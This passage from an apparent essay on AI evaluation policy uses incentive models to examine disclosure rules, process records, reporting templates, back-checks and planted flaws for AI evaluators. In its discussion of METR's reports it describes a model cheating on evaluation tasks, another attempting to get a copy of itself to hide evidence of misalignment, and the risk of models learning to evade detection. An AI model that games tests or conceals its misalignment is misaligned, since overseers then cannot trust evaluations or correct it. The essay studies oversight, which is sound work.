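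Shavell concludes that buyers, by contrast, may need the right to stay silent. A company that surveys land for oil before making an offer would have little reason to pay for the survey if it had to tell the owner the result. AI evaluators are in a somewhat similar position with their methods. An evaluator that invents a new way of breaking safeguards can use it in later engagements, and would have less reason to invent one if it had to publish every detail. A rule could require evaluators to disclose the flaws they find without requiring them to publish the full details of how they found them.

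### What the argument assumes

The sellers in these models want a high price and pay for the tests themselves. AI developers fit that description reasonably well, but many evaluators don't. An evaluator that gains more from a finding than from a null report (b greater than a) will publish its findings anyway, so a duty to disclose won't change how hard it searches.

An evaluator that prefers approval is more likely to hide a flaw, but letting it do so gives it no reason to search, because it gets the null report's payoff of a whether it hides a flaw or never looks for one. The developer in the worked example gained from testing because it could prove a good result. An AI evaluator can often prove that a flaw exists, but hardly ever that none does. Escudé finds that someone who can't prove anything better than what the reader already believes gains nothing from investigating. This considerably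 weakens the case against a duty to disclose flaws, although the argument still applies to a developer deciding whether to commission an evaluation that could reassure people.

The duty could do real damage if the evaluator is willing to tell the developer about a flaw but reluctant to tell the public. Suppose p = 0.2 and c = 0.1, and a private warning is worth 0.3 more to the evaluator than finding nothing, while a public finding is worth only 0.1 more because it annoys the developer. The evaluator chooses e = 0.6 if it is free to keep findings private, and e = 0.2 under the duty. If the developer fixes every flaw it hears about privately, 8% of systems still have a flaw after the evaluation, compared with 17% of the systems with null reports under the duty. But if the developer ignores private warnings, all 20% of systems that started with a flaw still have it, and nobody outside knows.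 To meet the principal's limit of 10%, the developer would have to fix at least five in six of the flaws it is told about privately. A sensible compromise is to let the evaluator warn the developer first and publish after a fixed delay.

The argument also assumes that the principal believes the plea "we didn't test" and accepts it. The table shows what happens in the worked example if the principal refuses to accept it.

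| Rule | Payoff from testing | Payoff from not testing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure, "not tested" accepted | 0.4 | 0.5 | Nobody tests |
| Voluntary disclosure | 0.4 | 0 | Everybody tests, bad results stay hidden but silence reveals them |
| Mandatory disclosure, untested systems treated as worthless | 0.4 | 0 | Everybody tests and publishes |

Testing is worthwhile as long as the principal values untested systems below 0.4, so it doesn't have to treat them as worthless. That valuation is hard to stick to, because a system that nobody has tested is worth 0.5 on average and a buyer would be tempted to pay that. A regulator can commit more easily than a buyer by refusing to approve any system without an evaluation.

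Developers usually know something about their systems before any test, which makes the plea less believable. Suppose half of them are confident, with an 80% chance that their system is good, and half are worried, with a 20% chance. Under mandatory disclosure, the confident ones test, since this yields 0.7 and an untested system is worth at most 0.5. Buyers can then infer that anyone who hasn't tested is worried, and they value those systems at 0.2. Worried developers still don't test, because they would get only 0.1 by doing so. Under voluntary disclosure, both kinds test. The duty therefore deters the developers whose systems most need a test, although it does reveal who they are. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reaches a related conclusion about sales, that when owners know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome and voluntary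 disclosure can be more efficient.

The simplest reply to the argument is to require a search as well as disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can avoid liability either by disclosing what it learns or by learning nothing. A duty to search would rule out the second option. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could regulate the search perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, US bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

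AI evaluation is harder to specify than either. The principal in the running example needs e to be at least 5/9. A regulator can require a list of tests or a number of days, but an evaluator could comply with both and still search badly. Requiring a minimum search stops a developer from avoiding evaluation altogether, but it does much less to stop an evaluator from searching without real effort.

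### Choosing what not to learn

A duty to disclose covers only what someone has learned, so they can avoid it by choosing what to learn. Escudé studies a sender who investigates in private at no cost and then tries to persuade a receiver that something is good. The sender can prove some claims but not how it investigated.

In one example, the chance that the thing is good starts at one in three. The sender gains 1 if the receiver ends up believing the chance is at least 40%, and 3 if the receiver believes it is at least 80%. The sender can prove only that the chance is at least 50%. It would like to run an investigation that leaves the receiver believing the chance is either zero or 80%. The 80% result would occur five times in twelve, for an average gain of 1.25.

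But the receiver sees only a certificate for 50%. The receiver knows the sender could secretly loosen the investigation to get the certificate more often, so it gives the certificate no more credit than it strictly proves. The sender therefore investigates just well enough to reach 50%. It gets the certificate two thirds of the time and gains an average of only 0.67.

The sender in this example hides nothing, and the receiver ends up believing exactly what the sender believes. Requiring full disclosure would therefore achieve nothing unless the receiver could also verify more. An AI evaluator that wanted to reassure people could also do so without hiding anything, by choosing a test that a weak system might pass and publishing the full result.

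Escudé finds that the receiver does best by giving credit only for conclusive proof, because the sender then has to learn the truth, good or bad, to have any chance of persuading the receiver. This advice needs adjusting for AI, where learning is expensive and nobody can conclusively prove that a system is safe. A principal that accepted only conclusive proof would give evaluators no reason to look for reassuring evidence. It would do better to set the standard about as high as a good evaluator can reach. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, reach a similar conclusion about sellers who choose their own tests. They expect simple pass-or-fail tests to dominate such a market, and find that a planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard for certification.

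A better test can also make a claim of ignorance less believable, without any new law. In another of Escudé's examples, the odds start even, and the sender gains 2 as long as the receiver still believes they are even. If no claim can be proved, the sender does best to learn nothing. But if it becomes possible to prove a chance of 90% or more, which is worth 3, the receiver expects the sender to look for this proof and takes "I don't know" to mean that it looked and failed. The sender finds the proof five times in nine and gains 1.67 on average, less than the 2 it gained when it could prove nothing. If AI evaluators developed a respected test of safeguards that a sound system could pass cheaply, developers who hadn't taken it would face more pressure to explain why.

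The test's designer also has interests. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) compares a profit-seeking certifier with a regulator that wants transparency. The certifier designs its service so that some sellers buy information and others stay uninformed, which recreates the conditions under which unravelling fails. The regulator prefers a less precise test that more sellers pass, because buyers can then infer more from a seller's silence.

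### Paying for evidence instead of demanding it

A principal can also reward disclosure, which avoids having to prove that an evaluator hid something. But the rewards themselves could give evaluators a reason to hide what they know or delay reporting it.

Suppose a tester is trying to break a safeguard that is equally likely to be weak or strong. A week's work costs the tester $5,000. It breaks a weak safeguard half the time and never breaks a strong one. The chance of success is therefore one in four, so the bonus for a break has to be at least $20,000 to cover the tester's cost on average. If the tester finds out early that the safeguard is weak, the chance rises to one in two and a $10,000 bonus would be enough. A principal that learned this would want to cut the bonus, so the tester keeps quiet about it.

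*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) analyses a much richer version of this problem, in which an agent works for many periods and may privately get good news about a project before it succeeds. The principal does best by announcing a schedule of bonuses in advance, based on when success comes and not on what the agent has reported. The bonuses rise during a research stage, then fall to a level at which only an agent with good news continues. The principal still benefits from the agent's private knowledge, because promising projects continue and others stop. Making the good news checkable doesn't help, since the agent can still withhold it.

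Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether a research project continues but generally sets funding amounts when it makes the award. Bad news is easier to handle because, under conditions Li identifies, the principal simply stops the project when it hears bad news, and the agent has no reason to misreport.

In AI evaluation, a sign of weakness is bad news for the developer but good news for a tester who gets a bounty for each break. Such a tester has a reason to delay reporting a suspicion if the developer might patch the weakness before the tester has a working attack. A principal that wants early warnings should therefore make sure that reporting a suspicion doesn't reduce the tester's eventual reward.

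Zou (2026), in *Brave New Data*, asks how to pay an expert who already has a private opinion and can search for proof of either answer to a yes-or-no question. The expert can withhold proof but can't fabricate it. In the best contract, the principal pays for proof and pays nothing if the expert presents none, and the payment doesn't depend on the opinion the expert gave at the start. The expert then discloses any proof it finds, even without a duty to do so.

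Experts paid for proof look for what they expect to find, even when finding it would not change the principal's decision. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance a system is flawed and tells the principal so. The principal would already reject the system, so proof of a flaw changes nothing. A search for a flaw could change the decision only by failing, and in Zou's model it would have to be thorough enough to find an existing flaw more than 75% of the time. Otherwise, the chance of a flaw would not drop below 50%. Proof that the system was sound would change the decision at once, but the expert thinks they are unlikely to find it.

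Zou shows that the principal should tolerate such confirmatory search when searching takes little effort. Equal rewards for both kinds of proof then lead experts to search so thoroughly that finding no proof is nearly as informative as finding it. When searching takes more effort, the principal should reward only one kind, even if it cares equally about both. At the point where rewarding one kind becomes better than rewarding both, the reward rises from about 0.161 to 0.185 (where a wrong decision means a loss of 1), but the chance of having to pay it drops from 73% to 45%. With only one kind rewarded, experts who lean toward the other conclusion look for evidence that would overturn their own opinion.

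AI evaluation is already one-sided because evaluators can prove that a system has flaws but not that it has none. By Zou's reasoning, which experts give the best value for a bounty on flaws depends on the cost of searching. At a moderate cost, experts who expect to find a flaw search so hard that finding nothing is informative too, and they improve the decision more than experts who are equally confident that the system is safe. At a high cost, nobody searches that hard. In Zou's example, if searching is that costly and an expert puts the chance of a flaw above about 53%, their search never changes the principal's decision, and the bounty only pays them to confirm it. Zou assumes that experts care only about money, so these results don't cover an evaluator that wants the system approved.

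### Whether evaluators should disclose their own leanings

Knowing an evaluator's interests helps a principal judge how hard the evaluator probably searched. But publishing those interests can change what the evaluator is willing to report. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) study a panel of named experts who each have evidence about a yes-or-no question and a leaning towards one answer, such as a financial tie or an institutional position. An expert who reports against that leaning personally loses something by doing so. The correct answer is revealed later, and the experts want the public to think they are capable.

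An auditor who knows the experts' leanings commits to one of three policies: publish nothing, publish each expert's leaning by name, or publish only how many experts lean each way. The auditor does this after the experts have submitted their reports, so they can't adapt to it.

Naming experts gives them the weakest incentive for candour. If the public knows that an expert leans towards "safe", it discounts a report of "safe", but it also excuses the expert when that report proves wrong, since any expert with that leaning might have written it. Secrecy removes this excuse. On a panel where almost everyone follows their leaning, the reputational reward for reporting contrary evidence is four times as large under secrecy as under naming.

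Publishing only how many experts lean each way works even better, but the benefit depends heavily on having a large panel. Readers don't know which experts lean which way, so they have to work out from all the reports together who followed a leaning and who followed the evidence. This makes a rare report against a leaning stand out.

| Experts on the panel | Reward for candour if the auditor publishes names | Reward if it publishes only the count |
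|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 58% |
| 10 | 25% | 100% |
| 50 | 25% | 120% |

The gap in reward between naming and secrecy narrows as experts become more candid. If experts already follow contrary evidence half the time, and that evidence is right 70% of the time, the reward under naming is 43% of the reward under secrecy. If they always follow it, the rewards are equal.

Lukyanov and Salakhov also prove that, however the experts behave, readers learn as much about the truth from the named reports and the count as they would from the full list of leanings. They find that under some conditions only the count supports informative reports, though even then the experts could still all follow their leanings.

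Most AI evaluations involve only one evaluating organisation, and with one expert, publishing the count also reveals who made the report. The leanings of METR and Apollo Research are hardly secret anyway. Lukyanov and Salakhov's model also assumes that experts already have their evidence, so it can't show whether disclosure makes them search harder. The truth about an AI system may never become known, and in that case they find that naming and secrecy both give experts almost no reputational reason to start reporting against their leanings. Publishing the count in a large panel still gives up to three quarters of the reward that secrecy gives when the truth is known.

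A single evaluator should therefore probably disclose its interests by name, because readers need them to interpret a null report and hiding them is unlikely to work. Publishing only the count is worth trying for a panel of ten or more reviewers who vote on whether a developer's safety case holds up, if their ties aren't already public. The body that appoints the panel would still need to see the names so it could exclude anyone whose ties were too strong.

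## Reports that record how the search was done

An evaluator's interests give readers only an indirect clue to how hard it searched. The evaluator can also describe its search in a process record, which states what it tried and what access, time and staff it had, regardless of what it found.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, is nearly a null report. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement, based partly on an estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and partly on the absence of risky changes in the model's design and training. To judge how reassuring this is, a reader would want to know how hard METR pushed the model and how it knew about the training.

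### What a reader can learn from a process record

Suppose again that half of all evaluators are careful (e = 0.8) and half are careless (e = 0.2). The chance of a flaw after a null report is then about 11%, just above the principal's limit of 10%. Now suppose every report has to state the staff-hours spent. Careful evaluators spend at least 100 hours on 90% of their engagements, and careless ones on 20%. If a null report states at least 100 hours, the chance of a flaw is about 7% and the principal approves. If it states fewer, the chance is about 15% and the principal doesn't. Staff-hours are a crude measure, since careless evaluators sometimes spend 100 hours too, but they help the principal decide which null reports to rely on.

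A record also gives evaluators a reason to search. Suppose the principal can work out e from the record and approves a null report only if e is at least 5/9. A search that thorough costs the evaluator about $15,400. The evaluator will do it if an approved null report and a verified finding are each worth $16,000 to it and a rejected null report is worth nothing. When effort was hidden, a finding had to be worth about $278,000 more than a null report to motivate the same search.

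Recording how the search was done gives evaluators a reason to search, but not to report the results honestly. An evaluator that gains more from approval than from a finding can carry out the search, record every hour of it and leave out the flaw it found.

In practice, records list inputs such as hours, queries and methods but not e itself, so the reader has to guess how likely the search was to catch a flaw. The closest entry to e would be how often the evaluator's method catches a model known to have the flaw, which Kaur found laboratories almost never report. Even a complete record doesn't change the statistical limit on what a clean run can prove.

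### Entries that are hard to fake

An entry in a report helps the reader only if it is harder for a careless evaluator to write than for a careful one. A careless evaluator can write "we tested the model rigorously" as easily as a careful one. If every evaluator writes it, the chance that the model has a flaw after a null report stays at 11%.

| Entry | What it would take to fake | What a true entry leaves open |
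|---|---|---|
| Log of queries, with times | Running the queries, or inventing a log that conflicts with the developer's own | Whether the queries were varied or just reworded |
| Staff-hours | Timesheets and payroll that agree with the false figure | Whether staff were inventing attacks or waiting for a script to finish |
| Access level and dates | A developer willing to go along with it | Whether the evaluator made use of the access |
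| Elicitation methods tried, each with its results | Believable results for methods nobody ran | Whether the people who ran them were any good |
| "Rigorous" or "comprehensive" | Nothing | Everything |

(Elicitation means the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to get a model to show what it can do.)

The entries near the top of the table are hard to fake because someone else holds a matching record, but a false entry is risky only if somebody occasionally compares the two. The developer may overstate the access it gave, since a clean result looks better if the evaluator had generous access.

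Readers can probably learn more from results listed by method than from a total number of queries, because an evaluator can pad even a truthful log with reworded prompts. If a report lists the kinds of attack the evaluator tried, readers can think of others it didn't try.

### What an estimate of 11.3 hours leaves out

METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed only in how they treated the model's cheating. METR could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate from its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, and truthfully said it had followed its usual procedure.

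A reader would then have put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A reader who saw only the figure of over 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both. METR's longest tasks take a person only about a day, so 270 hours is an extrapolation, and METR says it is well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

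A confidence interval wouldn't have solved the problem, because it reflects only the uncertainty that remains once METR has chosen a rule for handling cheating, not the uncertainty about which rule to choose. The interval around 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates. Leaving out the attempts with cheating isn't a neutral compromise, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval around the resulting estimate of 71 hours stretches to 11,400 hours.

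The estimate of 11.3 hours also depends on how much of the cheating METR caught. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Its summary lists the access OpenAI gave but not how many hours staff spent looking for cheating. A principal would need that number to judge how many cases they missed.

Readers also need some facts about the developer's work. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents, because this suggested it would also catch worse ones. METR might worry more if a future model seemed to misbehave much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A reader interpreting a report of good behaviour would therefore want to know how closely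 the developer monitored internal use, and whether it had trained the model against its chain of thought, which can teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle this question, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Four templates

Several groups have proposed lists of what a report should contain. They differ a good deal in how much they ask about effort.

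*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most demanding proposal for recording how the search was done. Its checklist includes the number of auditors, the time each one spent, the computing resources, the level of access, and anything the developer kept off limits. Evaluators also state what they left out of scope, whether they had enough time, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether they had any incentive to find flaws. They can skip questions that don't apply.

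*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard mainly for developers that test their own models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its summary checklist has no entry for staff-hours, but it covers in more detail how well the testers used their time. Testers have to describe how they elicited the model's abilities, which safeguards were active, how many runs they did and what happened under other test conditions. This addresses a common problem with null reports, where a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't bring out its full abilities.

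STREAM also covers which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, what would overturn the report's conclusions, and whether the testers registered those conditions in advance. Testers who did so can't easily redefine success when the results come in. It also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

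Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, observe that evaluators have rarely adopted long forms that must be filled in by hand. Their software instead collects what is already public about benchmark results and flags what is missing, and no field is compulsory. The cards leave decisions about process, including pilot runs and commitments made before testing, to linked records such as preregistration systems. This makes the cards easy to adopt, but most of the evidence about effort will be recorded elsewhere or not at all.

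The international network of government institutes has published a series of posts on good practice. Canada's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED), lists five items that evaluators should share at a minimum: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends that evaluators state how far people checked any automated scoring. This disclosure is a useful sign of effort because such checks are slow and easy to skip.

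| Template | Staff and time | Access and elicitation | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Number of auditors, their time, whether it was enough | Access level, documents supplied, tools used | What the evaluator excluded and what the developer kept off limits |
| STREAM | Time to interpret results before release | Exact version, active safeguards, elicitation methods, number of runs | What would overturn the conclusions, disagreements about results |
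| Evaluation Cards | Process decisions left to linked records | Prompt format and model settings, if published | Flags for missing information |
| ISED guidance | Not in the minimum list | Version, settings and prompts | Caveats, uncertainty, extent of human checking |

The best format for a principal worried about hidden effort would combine the questions on resources from Audit Cards with those on elicitation from STREAM. The principal needs both to judge the search, because testers could spend a thousand staff-hours using poor prompts, or use excellent methods for only ten minutes each.

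Some entries can't be public, since a full list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent third party and include its statement in the report.

### What reports have recorded so far

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators. On each of nine items, a report got 2 for full coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none. The scores measure what a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. For example, a report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would get full marks for the item on review.

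| Item | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (selection, pay, conflicts of interest) | 0.15 |
| All items | 0.86 |

The reports scored lowest on the two items a principal most needs to judge effort. Only 7 of the 20 gave any information on access and resources, and none covered them fully. Only 3 gave any information on integrity, and it was mostly about the people hired to provide a human comparison.

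Outside evaluators' reports scored only slightly higher than developers'. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes averaged about 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the other 13, and all seven scored zero for integrity. Rules and guidance had given outside evaluators little reason to do better. Of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two required or recommended reporting the auditors' access and resources.

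Twenty hand-picked reports and a three-point scale can't support fine comparisons, and the sample ends in February 2025. Some evaluators have become more open since then. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a note on its independence, and SecureBio has disclosed how many days it had with a model.

Ghosh and colleagues find similar gaps in a much larger set of about 102,000 public benchmark results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider reported comparable results, the developers supplied none of these details and the outsiders supplied 16.6%. Some of the missing details may exist in documents the software didn't collect. The gaps still matter, because when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores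 differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

A template alone probably won't get evaluators and developers to fill these gaps. In interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), developers gave low priority to disclosures that didn't help sell the product or meet a legal requirement. The study covers topics such as bias and environmental impact, not dangerous capabilities, but the same incentives seem likely to apply. A principal that wants process records will probably have to refuse reports without them.

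### When only the recorded work gets done

The main objection to templates is that evaluators will do what they have to record and neglect everything else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made the general argument in a 1991 paper on multitasking. When a worker's tasks compete for the same time and attention, and the employer can measure only some of them, paying more for the measured tasks leads the worker to do less of the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. The paper concludes that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay, even if the performance measure is perfectly accurate for the tasks it covers.

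AI evaluation has both kinds of task. Suppose an evaluator has 100 hours, and a flaw is equally likely to be one that standard benchmarks can find or one that only inventive attacks can find. For each kind, the chance of finding the flaw is √(hours/100), where the hours are those spent on the right work, so 50 hours gives a 71% chance and 100 hours gives certainty. The best plan is to spend 50 hours on each, which gives e = 0.71. If the template records only benchmarks and the evaluator spends all 100 hours on them, e drops to 0.5. The record looks twice as thorough because it shows 100 hours of benchmarks instead of 50, but the chance of a flaw after a null report rises from about 7% to 11%, and the principal should no longer approve.

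Whether the template does more harm than good depends on what the evaluator would have done without it. If the evaluator would have worked only 30 hours, split evenly, e would have been 0.39, so even a badly designed template that gets it to spend 100 hours on benchmarks is an improvement. In this example, the template makes things worse only if the evaluator would otherwise have worked more than 50 hours. The objection is therefore strongest when templates are imposed on diligent evaluators and weakest in a market where many evaluators do almost nothing.

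Inventive attacks can also earn some reward, because others can verify any flaw they uncover. An evaluator that gains a lot from findings will keep looking for them whatever it has to record. One that would rather see the system approved, or doesn't care either way, is more likely to limit itself to the listed tests.

Filling in the template also takes time. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this could be hard for small organisations and urgent evaluations. If an evaluator has four days with a model, as SecureBio had with Astra, a record that takes half a day to write uses an eighth of that time. ISED warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming, and wants templates to stay flexible.

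Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A principal could hire one evaluator to run standard tests and keep a full record of the process, and a second to search however it likes, with a reward for each verified flaw. If the second evaluator reported no flaws, that result would be hard to interpret, but the principal could still rely on the first evaluator's record.

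### Florida's restaurant inspectors and their handheld computers

Restaurant inspections in Florida offer a partial test of whether a more detailed list improves or distorts a search. Inspectors used to mark violations on a two-page paper form with 55 broad categories. In November 2003 the state began introducing handheld computers that reminded them of about 1,000 specific violations. Inspectors could also use the computers to look up a restaurant's earlier reports and submit the new one immediately.

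Better inspection raises the number of violations that inspectors report, but restaurants that expect better inspection clean up, which lowers it. Jin and Lee (2013) separated these effects in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* by looking at the first time an inspector arrived with a handheld device. The restaurant had prepared for a paper inspection, so any jump in violations should come from the inspector's search and not from a dirtier kitchen.

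Their main data cover about 290,000 routine inspections of 51,000 restaurants by 271 inspectors, up to June 2009. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same restaurant. A restaurant's record did not systematically affect whether its inspector used a handheld device, because each district handed out the devices on a set date and technical faults later forced many inspectors back to paper for a while.

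The first handheld inspection found 11.3% more violations, nearly one more than the average of about eight. An improvement that large would raise an AI evaluator's e from 0.5 to just over the 5/9 that the principal needs. The increase was about the same for critical and noncritical violations, so inspectors weren't just padding their reports with trivial items. It was statistically significant only in categories with at least ten specific violations, and largest in those with 20 or more. This suggests the device worked mainly by reminding inspectors of things that are easy to forget.

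Reported violations fell by about 5% with each further handheld inspection, partly because restaurants cleaned up and perhaps partly because inspectors then searched less hard. After ten or more handheld inspections, inspectors reported about as many violations as they would have on paper, although the kitchens were probably cleaner. A principal that judged the new system by the number of findings would have concluded that it had stopped working.

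The results give little evidence that a longer list makes inspectors neglect other things. Detection didn't fall significantly in the categories with few specific items, where the reminders helped least. Hazards that weren't on the list are harder to study because inspectors didn't record them, but serious neglect of them should have made more people ill. Instead, a complete switch from paper to handhelds was associated with a drop of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of a restaurant-related outbreak in a given county and 15-day period, from an average of 4.5%. That estimate is significant only at the 90% level. Districts inspected fewer restaurants during the months when inspectors were learning to use the devices, but this slowdown had disappeared by 2005.

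Two differences limit how far this carries over to AI. First, Florida's inspectors earned a fixed salary, so they gained nothing by concentrating on listed items. Holmström and Milgrom's argument is about workers who are rewarded for what the employer measures, and an AI evaluator whose null report wins approval only if the form is complete has a much stronger reason to concentrate on what the form lists. Second, Florida already knew most of what can go wrong in a kitchen and listed 1,000 hazards, so inspectors may have had little outside the list to neglect. The most important flaws in an AI system may be ones that nobody has listed yet. The study is therefore good evidence that prompts help people search thoroughly for known problems, but much weaker evidence about templates used to decide who gets approval.

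Records can also narrow the next search. Jin and Lee suggest that Florida's returning inspectors reported fewer violations than newcomers partly because they concentrated on areas where they had found problems before. After adjusting for inspectors' different priorities, new inspectors still reported 13% to 18% more violations than returning inspectors did on their second visit. A handheld device that brings up old reports could strengthen this habit.

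An AI evaluator with a detailed record of the last evaluation could fall into the same habit, and a developer could patch only the attacks listed in it. But a new evaluator can also use the record to see what others have already covered and start somewhere else. A principal could encourage this by changing evaluators between models and withholding the old record until the new evaluator has drawn up its own plan.

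### Making templates harder to game

Principals can keep templates and still reduce box-ticking, for example by drawing some of the items at random after the work is finished. In the example with two kinds of flaw, suppose the evaluator has to document its work on whichever kind the principal draws, and show at least a 5/9 chance of having found a flaw of that kind. To be sure of passing, it needs to spend about 31 hours on each kind. If it spends all 100 hours on benchmarks, it fails half the time. Random drawing also saves some reporting time, because the evaluator has to write up only one part in full. But the principal can draw only from areas it has thought of, and evaluators will soon learn what those areas are.

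A free-text section lets evaluators describe work that the template's designers didn't foresee, but they may fill it with general claims of rigour. Its length doesn't show how diligent they were, as the inspectors in Ibanez and Toffel's study wrote comments of about the same length however tired they were. The section is more useful if evaluators have to name particular attacks, say why they thought each might work and attach the transcripts. Such accounts make reports harder to compare, so they suit a principal with expert staff better than one that only wants to show that an evaluation was done.

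The most useful addition may be a required statement of what the evaluator did not try. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol includes a similar statement, that the testing focused on the model's capabilities and not its alignment. Such admissions are believable because they make the evaluator's work look less complete, and the principal can use them directly. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of the flaws in the areas it searches, but half of all serious flaws lie in areas it says it did not search. Overall e is then 0.4, and the chance of a flaw after a null report is 13%. The principal should withhold approval or pay someone to search the rest.

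The statement also changes who is to blame for a missed flaw. The evaluator's reputation should suffer more if the flaw turns up in an area it implied it had covered than in one it said it had skipped, because in the second case the principal knew the risk. Evaluators might respond by listing every test they can think of that they didn't run, to avoid blame for any failure. Limiting the list to, say, five omissions, ranked by how likely each is to hide a serious flaw, would make it less useful as a defense and force evaluators to think about where they would have searched next.

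## How far an evaluator's work can be checked

Evaluators write their own process records, so a principal still has to decide whether to believe them. Checks make false claims riskier, but most checks test only part of what the principal wants to know.

### Repeating some of the work

Suppose the principal picks a share q of engagements at random and pays someone to back-check them. Each back-check exposes skipped work with probability d, and an evaluator that skipped work then pays a penalty F. Skipping costs the evaluator qdF on average, so it does better to work carefully if

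qdF ≥ the amount it saves by skipping work

If careful work costs $50,000 more than careless work, the principal back-checks one engagement in ten, and back-checks always expose skipped work (d = 1), F has to be at least $500,000. If back-checks expose only half of skipped work, the minimum rises to $1 million.

A small nonprofit may be unable to pay either amount. If the most it can lose is $100,000, the principal has to back-check half of its engagements, even if back-checks never fail. Lost future work also counts towards F, but an evaluator that does assessments unpaid, as METR does, has no fees to lose. It would mainly risk its access and reputation.

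The principal could offer a reward instead of threatening a fine. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study a principal that can pay for a second opinion on work it didn't observe in *Clause for Concern*. In one of their examples, scaled here to dollars, careful work costs the worker $50,000 and is worth $100,000 to the principal, which can confirm it only through a $50,000 inspection. If the two could trust each other, they would gain $50,000 between them, but a principal that always inspects spends that whole gain on inspections.

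Random inspection could solve this if the evaluator accepted a high chance of earning nothing. The principal could inspect one job in ten, pay $500,000 when the inspection confirms careful work, and pay nothing otherwise. It would then spend an average of $50,000 on the work and $5,000 on inspections, and keep $45,000. Inspecting one job in a hundred and paying $5 million would leave it with $49,500. Garbuz and colleagues show that the principal can always gain a little more by inspecting less and promising more, so there is no best contract. But an evaluator with salaries to pay could hardly accept a 90% chance of earning nothing, let alone 99%. Garbuz and colleagues also consider contracts in which pay after an inspection can't exceed pay without one. A best contract then exists, but in this example it brings the principal's gain back to zero.

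The principal also has to carry out the back-checks it announced. By the time they are due, the evaluator has finished its work, and the principal could save money by quietly cancelling them. An outside body that makes the random draw and holds the budget would remove that temptation.

The size of d depends on what the back-checker does. Suppose an evaluator claims its staff read 1,000 transcripts for signs of cheating, and 5% of the transcripts contain cheating. A back-checker rereads 50 of them, and the evaluator is penalised if it missed cheating in two or more. An evaluator that marked every transcript "no cheating" without reading any would be penalised 72% of the time, while an honest one that spots 90% of cheating would be penalised 2.6% of the time.

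A back-checker could also search the system again from scratch. In the running example, where one system in five has a serious flaw, a second evaluator with e = 0.8 would find a missed flaw after 12.8% of a careless evaluator's searches (e = 0.2) and 3.2% of a careful one's (e = 0.8). These chances are so close that the penalty must be very large to deter careless work, and careful evaluators sometimes pay it for honest misses. The table assumes that careless work saves $50,000 per engagement and that the principal back-checks one engagement in ten.

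| What the back-check does | Penalised if careless | Penalised if careful | Penalty needed | Average cost to a careful evaluator per engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects skipped work without error | 100% | 0% | $500,000 | $0 |
| Rereads 50 transcripts | 72% | 2.6% | $720,000 | $1,900 |
| Searches for flaws again | 12.8% | 3.2% | $5.2 million | $16,700 |

Back-checking more engagements lowers the penalty but doesn't change the values in the last column. A principal should therefore use back-checks mainly to test whether the evaluator did the work it recorded. A new search is still worth paying for if the principal wants to find the flaw, but its result is a poor basis for punishing an evaluator who missed the flaw.

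### Planting flaws for the evaluator to find

A back-checker who searches again doesn't know how many flaws there were to find. The principal can avoid this problem by having someone hide known flaws in the system before the evaluator starts. If the evaluator finds seven out of ten, its e for flaws of that kind is about 0.7.

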